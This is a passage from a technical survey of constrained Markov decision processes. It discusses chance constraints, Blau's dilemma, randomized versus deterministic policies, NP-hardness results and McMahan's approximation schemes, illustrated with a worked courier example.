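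The violation rates show how often an expectation constraint permits something that the recursive constraint forbids. CGCP does not guarantee that the allowance stays positive, and its average cost was close to or below the ordinary limit in every problem. The rewards are also hard to compare, because ARCS searches large problems less effectively. With the limit set so high that it had no effect, ARCS reached a reward of only 15.3 on RockSample (5,7) after 1,000 seconds, while CGCP and an unconstrained solver both reached 24.0. Some of ARCS's lower reward in the larger problems may therefore come from its search rather than the constraint. Ho and colleagues add that ARCS may fail to terminate, and that their constraint still limits only an expectation.

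### Blau's dilemma

In a chance-constrained problem, free information can have negative expected value, which should never happen when the planner can ignore it. *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (Blau, 1974) gives an example in which the expected value of sample information, such as an imperfect forecast, is negative, and the expected value of perfect information is lower still.

Under a chance constraint, a free forecast can lower the average reward. Suppose a courier makes a single trip, by a slow road with a reward of 4 or a fast road with a reward of 10. The fast road goes over budget on 10% of days, which is the most the limit allows. Without a forecast, the courier always takes the fast road and earns 10. A forecast then divides the days into equal halves, one with no risk and one with a 20% risk on the fast road. If the limit must hold for each forecast, the courier has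 to take the slow road on the risky days, and the average reward falls to (10 + 4)/2 = 7. A courier who may toss a coin can take the fast road on half of the risky days, which keeps the risk at 10% and gives an average of 8.5.

The next table allows the coin and compares forecasts of different quality, with the limit applied after each forecast.

| Forecast | Average reward | Value of the forecast | Days over budget |
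|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | – | 10% |
| Half the days at 9% risk, half at 11% | 9.73 | −0.27 | 9.5% |
| Half the days at 0%, half at 20% | 8.5 | −1.5 | 5% |
| Perfect | 9.46 | −0.54 | 1% |

The weakest forecast and perfect information both have negative value, and perfect information is worth less, which matches Blau's ordering. The forecast in the third row is worth less than either, so the loss does not always grow with accuracy.

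All of these losses disappear if the 10% limit covers the average over all days, because the courier can then ignore the forecast and keep earning 10. If that overall limit were 5%, the forecast would help. The courier could earn 7 without it by going fast on half the days, or 8.5 with it by going fast on every good day and half of the bad ones, at the same overall risk. But under an average limit, the courier takes the fast road on days with a known risk of 20%. A planner with a hard limit has to accept either that free information can hurt or that risks can exceed the limit when the information arrives.

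Replanning raises the same issue, since the first trip's cost is a kind of forecast for the second. Reapplying the limit reduces the two-trip courier's earnings by 0.6. Seeing the first trip's cost is still worthwhile, because a courier who ignores it can earn at most 16.4.

Charnes and Cooper (1975), the founders of chance-constrained programming, replied to Blau in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis*. They split the dilemma into two anomalies: information can have negative value, and sample information can be worth more than perfect information. They also complained that Blau based broad philosophical objections on the dilemma but only sketched them. Jagannathan later showed that both anomalies disappear when the planner has a suitable utility function. *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained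 Programming Models”* pointed out that the problem with the utility function is not equivalent to the original chance-constrained problem, so Jagannathan's result doesn't refute Blau's example. Nau (1987), in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, reviewed this exchange and used a numerical example to show how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

The courier example supports the *Response*. Suppose going over budget does harm equal to 40 units of reward. With no forecast, the fast road is worth 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 6, which is better than the slow road's 4. With the forecast of 0% or 20%, the courier goes fast on good days and slow on bad ones, for an average of 7. The forecast now adds 1, but only because a penalty for harm has replaced the limit.

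A parallel dispute concerned chance constraints in general. In *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981), Hogan, Morris and Thompson compared them with stochastic programming with recourse, which lets the planner correct a bad outcome later at a cost. They found little evidence that practitioners used chance constraints with the necessary care, and called the method seriously deficient for modelling. Charnes and Cooper answered in a *Response* (1983) that the critics had analysed their own example wrongly. Hogan and colleagues called that point tangential in *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper* (1984) and kept their conclusions.

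### Would a rational planner toss the coin?

Expected-utility theory holds that a rational agent assigns a number to each outcome and maximizes its average. Such an agent never strictly gains from a coin toss, since the toss is worth a weighted average of its branches. Let L be the harm, in units of reward, when the two-trip courier goes over budget. The policies are then worth

- always fast: 20 − 0.25L
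- cautious: 17
- the coin toss between them: 18.2 − 0.1L.

All three policies tie when L equals the critical price of 12. Always fast is best below that price, and the cautious policy is best above it. If L is 20, always fast is worth 15, the cautious policy 17 and the coin toss 16.2, so the coin toss is worth 0.8 less than the cautious policy. The planner with the 10% limit still tosses the coin, because the constraint doesn't depend on L.

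This behaviour violates the independence axiom, one of the assumptions behind expected utility. If an agent prefers the cautious policy to the always-fast policy, the axiom requires it to prefer the cautious policy to any coin toss between the two. The constrained planner rejects the always-fast policy but ranks the coin toss first.

Randomizing can also help under other ways of measuring risk. *“Dice”-sion Making Under Uncertainty* (Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2019) examines when a random decision reduces risk for a planner who minimizes a single risk measure. Randomizing never helps if the risk of a mixture is always at least as high as the lowest risk among its parts. Most of the common risk measures have this property. Randomizing also never helps if both the risk measure and the set of possible decisions are convex, because the planner can then choose a compromise between two decisions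 instead of randomizing between them.

The mean semi-variance is one of the exceptions. It is the average squared shortfall below the mean, minus the mean. In the working paper (2016), a manager must choose one of five projects, and the best single choice has a risk of −0.53. Choosing project 1 with probability 81% and project 4 otherwise lowers the risk to −0.69, although project 4 by itself has a risk of 1.13, the second worst of the five. Project 4's bad outcome is a loss of 0.10 million dollars, which is 2.75 million below its own mean but only about 1.02 million below the mean of the mixture. The coin flip reduces the measured shortfall by lowering the mean against which the loss is compared, so a manager who cares about the loss itself has little reason to value this reduction.

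The argument for randomizing is stronger when the probabilities are unknown. Suppose an urn holds red and blue balls in unknown proportions, and a player names a colour and then draws a ball. The player loses a dollar if the colours match and wins a dollar otherwise. A player who always names red loses an average of one dollar in the worst case, when every ball is red. Choosing the colour by a fair coin toss gives an average of zero whatever the urn contains. Delage and colleagues extend the project example by letting the probabilities deviate from their estimates within set bounds. The best single project then has a worst-case expected value of 0.50 million dollars, while a random choice among three projects has 1.48 million. They also prove that for any ambiguity-averse risk measure that meets a mild continuity condition, randomizing is strictly better in at least one problem.

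Some evidence suggests that this advantage holds outside the planner's own model. *The value of randomized strategies in distributionally robust risk averse network interdiction* (2020) used only 20 scenarios to compute plans for disrupting a network, then tested the plans on other scenarios. The randomized plans always had a lower average loss in the worst cases than the deterministic ones. The comparison covered only instances where randomizing had already improved the original result by at least 1%, so it doesn't show how often randomizing helps. *Randomized Robust Price Optimization* (2023) identifies pricing and product selection as decisions that sellers could randomize in practice.

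When the risk is known, the coin flip is easiest to defend if a regulator sets the limit. The regulator can cap the share of runs that go over budget without setting a price for each overrun, and the company has no authority to set one itself. With 1,000 runs a day, the company earns 18,200 by splitting the fleet and 17,000 by using the cautious policy everywhere, and both options meet the cap on average. The split uses the full quota, as a factory would use its emission permits, and it would be odd to call that irrational. A fair draw also keeps the dispatcher from always giving the risky runs to the same people. Delage and colleagues mention that ancient Athens filled public offices by lottery, as an example of using randomness to guard against deliberate interference.

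The objection is strongest for a single mission with an irreversible failure. There is no fleet to average over, and the people responsible can usually say something about how bad a failure would be. Unless that harm is exactly the critical value at which the two deterministic policies are equally good, one of them is better than the coin. The limit also gives them a reason to avoid information, because a forecast or the result of the coin flip may force them to cancel a plan they were allowed to carry out without it. Delage and colleagues report a broad consensus among economists that a decision-maker should not benefit from a coin whose result is known before the decision. In some theories, a coin can help someone who commits to a plan before seeing the result, but a mission director who can still cancel has not made that commitment.

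## Replacing a randomized policy with a deterministic one

An operator who rejects randomization needs a deterministic policy, and there are practical reasons to want one even where randomization is acceptable. McMahan opens his 2024 paper with a self-driving car that changes lanes at random, and argues that deterministic policies are predictable, easy to implement and better suited to coordinating several agents. Savas, Verginis and colleagues (2021), in *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints*, add that such policies need little computation and suit distributed systems. A one-lane bridge illustrates the coordination problem. If two approaching vehicles each toss a coin to decide whether to wait, half the time they both wait or both go. A fixed rule that northbound traffic waits avoids this.

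The cautious courier chooses its second road based on the cost of its first trip, so nobody can predict that choice until the cost is known, even though the courier never tosses a coin.

### The price for the courier

With an expected-cost budget of 1.2, the best randomized policy has a value of 15.2, and the best deterministic policy, which takes the fast action once, has a value of 14. With a 10% chance constraint, switching to a deterministic policy lowers the value from 18.2 to 17. Under an anytime constraint, or in the other cases where randomization isn't needed, the best deterministic policy has the same value as the best randomized one.

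The loss from using a deterministic policy often shrinks as runs get longer. Suppose the courier makes three trips with the same allowance per trip, so the expected-cost budget is 1.8. A randomized policy earns 12 + 6 × 1.8 = 22.8. A deterministic courier can take the fast road on the first trip, and on each later trip only if every earlier trip cost nothing. The expected cost is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.75 and the value is 22.5, so the loss is 0.3 instead of 1.2. Other problems may have no feasible deterministic policy, as with Main and Randour's commuter.

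### Why the most probable action is unsafe

A simple way to make a randomized policy deterministic is to always take its most probable action. The table shows the result for three policies that are all optimal for the budget of 1.2.

| Optimal randomized policy | After rounding | Value | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast first, then fast with probability 0.2 | Fast once | 14 | 1 |
| Fast first; if that cost nothing, fast again with probability 0.4, otherwise slow | Fast once | 14 | 1 |
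| Fast with probability 0.6 on each trip | Always fast | 20 | 2 |

The first two happen to give the best deterministic policy. The third, which an interior-point solver or a learner with an entropy bonus may return, gives a policy that exceeds the budget by two thirds. The randomized policy met the budget only because it took the slow road 40% of the time, and rounding removes those trips.

Chance constraints have the same problem. If the allowed risk δ is at most 25%, then after a first cost of 2 the optimal courier goes fast with probability 4δ. At δ = 10% that probability is 0.4, which rounds to 0 and gives the cautious policy. At δ = 15% it is 0.6, which rounds to 1, so the courier always goes fast and the risk is 25%, above the allowed 15%.

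Rounding can also stop an agent from ever finishing its task. In an example by Savas and colleagues, an agent must reach a target with probability one at the lowest discounted cost. It can wait for free or move to the target at a cost of 1. An agent that moves with probability p at each step arrives eventually, and its expected discounted cost is

p / (1 − β(1 − p)),

where β is the discount factor. With β = 0.9 and p = 0.01, this is about 0.092. The most probable action is to wait, so the rounded agent waits forever. (A smaller p always costs less, and p = 0 never arrives, so no optimal policy exists here, only ever better ones.) An agent with a clock needs no coin, because waiting 23 steps and then moving costs 0.9²³, or about 0.089.

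### Keeping the feasible part of a mixture

If a mixture of policies meets a single constraint on average, at least one of those policies meets it alone, and the planner can use that one. In the courier's mixture of the cautious and always-fast policies, only the cautious policy meets the chance constraint alone, and it is also the best deterministic choice.

The resulting deterministic policy depends on which mixture the planner starts from. With a budget of 1.2, a mixture of fast once (80%) and always fast (20%) has a value of 15.2 and is replaced by fast once, which has a value of 14. A mixture of always slow (40%) and always fast (60%) also has a value of 15.2, but it is replaced by always slow, which has a value of 8.

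No deterministic policy within the budget has a higher value than the optimal mixture, so further search can improve on the fallback by at most the difference in value between the two. In the Mars landing study by Ono and colleagues, falling back on the safer policy lengthened the expected drive by about 0.1%, which hardly justifies a search.

With two constraints, a randomized policy may satisfy both even when each deterministic policy it mixes violates one. Suppose one policy uses 2 units of fuel and no time, and another uses no fuel and 2 units of time. Choosing between them with a fair coin meets an average budget of 1 unit for each resource, but the first policy alone exceeds the fuel budget and the second alone exceeds the time budget.

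### Taking turns

When the constraint limits a long-run average, the planner can replace the coin with a fixed schedule. Suppose the courier makes its two trips every day, and its average daily cost may not exceed 1.2. It can go fast on both trips one day in five and on only one trip on the other four days. The average cost is then (2 + 4 × 1)/5 = 1.2 and the average value is (20 + 4 × 14)/5 = 15.2, the same as with the coin.

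Ross proved a general result of this kind for one constraint in *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints*. Under the same assumption as in his bound on randomization, a round-robin policy is optimal. A simple case shows why a fixed schedule can replace randomization. Suppose an optimal policy randomizes in only one state, where it picks action a with probability 0.2. What happens between two successive visits to that state depends only on the action taken at the first, so an agent that takes a on every fifth visit has the same long-run averages as one that randomizes. Ross conjectured that the same problem also has an optimal steering policy, which depends on the entire past but needs hardly more storage than an ordinary deterministic policy.

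A deterministic schedule can't replace randomization when the agent can make a choice only once. Suppose a courier may stay at its depot or move permanently to another, and the budget requires a probability of one half for each. No schedule can alternate between the depots, because the move is permanent. Tossing a coin every day also fails, because the courier would eventually be certain to move. The courier has to toss once and keep to the result. This fits the finding of *Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming* that, when a process can settle into separate regions, the optimal policy for long-run averages is in general randomized and time-dependent.

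A schedule can still work with discounting. Suppose the courier makes one trip a day forever, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a discounted expected-cost budget of 6. The courier can plan a fast trip on every day whose discounted expected cost fits within the unused budget. The resulting schedule is fast on the first eight days, slow on the next four, fast on the thirteenth, and so on. The later days always have enough discounted cost between them to use up the remaining budget, so the schedule matches the best randomized policy exactly. With a discount factor below 1/2 this can fail, because a skipped day may have a larger discounted cost than all later days together. A run with only two trips has too few days for such a schedule.

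### Searching with a mixed-integer program

The planner can also add determinism to the linear program as a requirement. For each state and step, introduce a variable d_h(s, a) that must be 0 or 1, and add

x_h(s, a) ≤ d_h(s, a) and Σ_a d_h(s, a) ≤ 1.

At most one action per state and step can then have a positive probability. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which solvers usually handle by branching.

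For the courier with a budget of 1.2, the solver first drops the 0-or-1 requirement and finds f₁ = 1 and f₂ = 0.2, for a value of 15.2. It then splits the problem into two cases, one for each road on the second trip. If the second trip takes the slow road, the best plan is to take the fast road first, for a value of 14. If the second trip takes the fast road, the relaxed problem gives f₁ = 0.2 and again a value of 15.2, so the solver splits on the first trip too. Taking the slow road first gives 14, and taking the fast road first exceeds the budget, so the best deterministic policy has a value of 14. In larger problems, each new split can double the number of cases.

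This program searches only over policies that do not depend on the first cost, so at a budget of 1.5 it would not find the cautious policy unless the planner augments the state.

Savas and colleagues use a mixed-integer program for an agent that must reach a target with the highest possible probability while minimizing discounted cost. The program needs two sets of occupancy variables, discounted ones for the cost and undiscounted ones for the probability of arrival, and the 0-or-1 variables d force both sets to use the same actions. Undiscounted visits can exceed 1, so the program divides them by a constant M before comparing them with d. M must be larger than the expected number of steps before arrival under any deterministic policy that qualifies, or the program can exclude the best policy. Finding the smallest safe M is NP-hard in general. When transitions are deterministic, the number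 of states is enough. For random transitions, Savas and colleagues set M to "some large" multiple of that number, without showing how to check that it suffices.

One approximation for larger problems discounts the cost in each state as if the agent had arrived there by the quickest route. This overstates the true discounted cost but removes any advantage from delay. The simplified problem has a deterministic solution that two linear programs can find.

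### Why the search is hard

McMahan's 2025 paper summarizes how the difficulty depends on the constraint and on whether the planner may randomize.

| Constraint | Best randomized policy | Best deterministic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Chance | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Anytime or almost-sure | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Requiring a deterministic policy makes the problem harder only in the first row. In the chain of take-or-skip choices, a deterministic policy can't take a fraction of an item, so planning under the expectation constraint becomes the knapsack problem. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that when the limits apply at particular states, computing a near-optimal stationary policy, one that depends only on the current state, is NP-hard even if the policy can randomize.

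The original proof used the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a route through a network can visit every node exactly once and return to the start. According to *Hamiltonian cycles and subsets of discounted occupational measures* (2018), Filar and Krass first embedded this problem in an MDP in 1994. In *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (2000), Feinberg showed that the Hamiltonian cycle problem is a special case of finding the best deterministic policy for a constrained discounted MDP. The conference version, *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes and Hamiltonian cycles* (1997), notes that a minor modification makes the problem solvable in polynomial time. Presumably the modification is to allow randomization.

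A short calculation shows how discounting can encode such a route. Let each node be a state and each link an action, and let the policy fix one link per node. An agent that returns to the start every k steps has a discounted number of visits there of

1 + β^k + β^(2k) + … = 1/(1 − β^k).

With four nodes and β = 0.9, the count is 5.26 for k = 2, 3.69 for k = 3 and 2.91 for k = 4. An agent that never returns has a count of 1. So if the constraints require a count of exactly 1/(1 − 0.9⁴), or about 2.91, a deterministic policy is feasible only if it follows a Hamiltonian cycle. A randomized agent can reach the same average without following one, by choosing a three-node loop 71% of the time and never returning otherwise.

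Savas and colleagues needed a new proof because a requirement on the probability of reaching a target is generally not a discounted constraint. They reduce from the Hamiltonian path problem, which asks for a route from an origin to a destination that visits every node exactly once. The agent must arrive with probability one and is penalized only on arrival. Discounting reduces the penalty for a later arrival, so the best policy delays arrival as long as possible. But a deterministic agent that ignores time can't visit any node twice, because it would repeat the loop forever and never arrive. With n nodes, the latest it can arrive is on move n − 1, after visiting all of them.

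The arrival cost is set so that only this latest arrival meets a target cost K. The printed proof uses K/β^(n−1), but the paper's formula discounts the last move by β^(n−2), so the arrival cost should be K/β^(n−2). With four nodes, K = 1 and β = 0.9, that is about 1.23. Arriving on the third move then costs 1, and arriving on the second costs about 1.11. A deterministic policy with a cost of at most K therefore exists exactly when the network has a Hamiltonian path. Savas and colleagues also show that a nearly optimal randomized policy is easy to compute for the same kind of problem.

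### Swapping the objective and the constraint

Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, but it can be approximated well. McMahan's 2024 scheme finds a deterministic policy that stays within the budget and has a value at most ε below that of the best deterministic one. Whether this was possible in polynomial time under an expectation constraint had been an open question for almost 25 years.

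Tracking the running total of cost doesn't help here, because an expectation constraint links different branches of a run. What the courier may spend after a high-cost first trip depends on what it would have spent after a low-cost one. McMahan instead looks for the lowest-cost deterministic policy worth at least v, for each value v, and then picks the highest v for which that policy stays within the budget.

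| Required value | Cheapest deterministic policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 8 | Always slow | 0 |
| Above 8, up to 14 | Fast once | 1 |
| Above 14, up to 17 | Cautious | 1.5 |
| Above 17, up to 20 | Always fast | 2 |

With a budget of 1.2, the courier can demand 14.

To compute such a table step by step, the planner adds a value demand to the state, which is the average reward the agent still has to earn. In state s with demand v, the agent picks an action a and also a demand v_{s′} for each state that may come next. These must satisfy

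r_h(s, a) + Σ_{s′} P_h(s′ | s, a) · v_{s′} ≥ v.

Suppose the courier must earn 17, and the next state records the first trip's cost. The fast road earns 10, which leaves an average of 7 for the second trip. The courier can demand 10 from the second trip if the first cost was 0, and 4 if it was 2. The first demand requires the fast road and the second allows the slow one, which gives the cautious policy. Setting the demands in advance coordinates the branches, so the courier can then minimize the cost of each branch separately.

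Two obstacles remain. There are exponentially many ways to divide a demand among the next states, and choosing the cheapest is again a knapsack problem. McMahan goes through the next states one at a time and keeps only the value promised so far. The number of possible demands can also be exponential, so he rounds demands and partial sums down to multiples of

ε / (H(S + 1) + 1).

For two steps, two states and ε = 0.7, the unit is 0.1. Rounding a demand down makes it easier to meet, so it can't raise the minimum cost. The rounding error therefore affects only the reward and not the budget, which is the reason for the swap. For the courier, even a loose tolerance gives the exact answer, because 14 is the only value from 13.3 to 14 that a policy within the budget can achieve.

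If r_max is the largest reward in absolute value, the running time grows as

H⁷ · S⁵ · A · (r_max/ε)³.

With 10 steps, 10 states, 2 actions and ε equal to a tenth of r_max, this is 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, so the theorem answers the theoretical question but doesn't guarantee a practical program. McMahan mentions a variant that is substantially faster. For non-negative rewards, a second version rounds by percentages and guarantees a fraction 1 − ε of the best deterministic value.

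### Which constraints the scheme covers

The scheme requires a cost that the planner can compute backward in time and, within each step, one next state at a time. Expectation constraints qualify because they sum the next states' costs, weighted by probability, as do almost-sure and anytime constraints, which take the largest cost among the possible next states. The scheme allows only one such constraint per problem, because even finding a feasible policy is NP-hard with two anytime constraints.

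The scheme does not cover chance constraints on the original state. They require the augmented state, which includes the running total. In the courier example, the scheme still works on the augmented state and returns the cautious policy. But the number of possible totals can be exponential, and rounding them changes which runs count as over budget.

No scheme of this type can avoid the problem unless P = NP. A scheme that never breaks the constraint must decide whether a feasible policy exists, and McMahan cites Xu and Mannor's result that this is NP-hard for a single chance constraint. Their proof has the gap described earlier, but a chain without any choices leads to the same conclusion. Suppose step i costs a whole number wᵢ with probability 1/2 and nothing otherwise. Over n steps, the risk of exceeding B is N/2ⁿ, where N is the number of sets of steps whose costs add up to more than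 B. An algorithm that could decide whether this risk is at most δ, for any δ, could find N by bisection. Repeating this for a budget of B − 1 would give a larger count exactly when some set adds up to B, which would solve the NP-hard subset-sum problem.

### Letting the budget slip instead

McMahan's 2025 paper, *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, gets around this by relaxing the constraint. Its algorithm returns a policy worth at least as much as the best feasible one but may exceed the budget by ε. Under a chance constraint, the policy's total cost exceeds B + ε with probability at most δ + ε. McMahan describes this as the first polynomial-time algorithm with any kind of guarantee for chance constraints. The algorithm also handles several constraints at once, including constraints of different types, and he states that the method extends to randomized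 policies.

The agent now carries an artificial budget instead of a value demand. When it acts, it assigns a budget to each possible next state. Under an expectation constraint, the action's cost plus the average of these budgets must not exceed the agent's current budget. A courier with a budget of 1.5 that goes fast first has 0.5 left on average, so it can assign a budget of 1 if the first cost is 0 and a budget of 0 if the first cost is 2. This again gives the cautious policy. The algorithm rounds budgets up, so the rounding error affects the cost.

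The two schemes can therefore return different policies for the same problem. With an expected-cost budget of 1.2 and a tolerance of 0.3, the 2024 scheme returns the fast-once policy, which is worth 14. The 2025 algorithm may return the cautious policy, which is worth 17 but has an expected cost of 1.5. Under the 10% chance constraint, a tolerance of 0.15 in the probability would permit the always-fast policy. A planner with a strict limit on expected cost should prefer the 2024 scheme. With a chance constraint or several constraints, the planner has to choose a tolerance small enough that the permitted excess does no harm.

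A small tolerance is expensive when there are many constraints. With m constraints the running time grows as

H^(6m+1) · S^(4m+2) · A · (cost range/ε)^(3m).

McMahan's vehicle must make deterministic decisions under limits on fuel, emissions and wear, so m = 3. Halving ε multiplies the bound by 2⁹ = 512, and doubling the number of steps multiplies it by 2¹⁹, or about 520,000. The chance constraint on wear also increases the number of states. If the number of constraints can grow with the size of the problem, even finding a policy that nearly meets them is NP-hard.

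The paper's experiment uses knapsack problems, where nothing is random, so it doesn't test dividing a budget among random outcomes, which is the part that makes constrained MDPs harder than knapsack. The new algorithm was faster than a textbook approximation scheme for knapsack and rarely exceeded the budget, which the textbook scheme never did. A version that learned the artificial budgets was faster still but exceeded the budget most.
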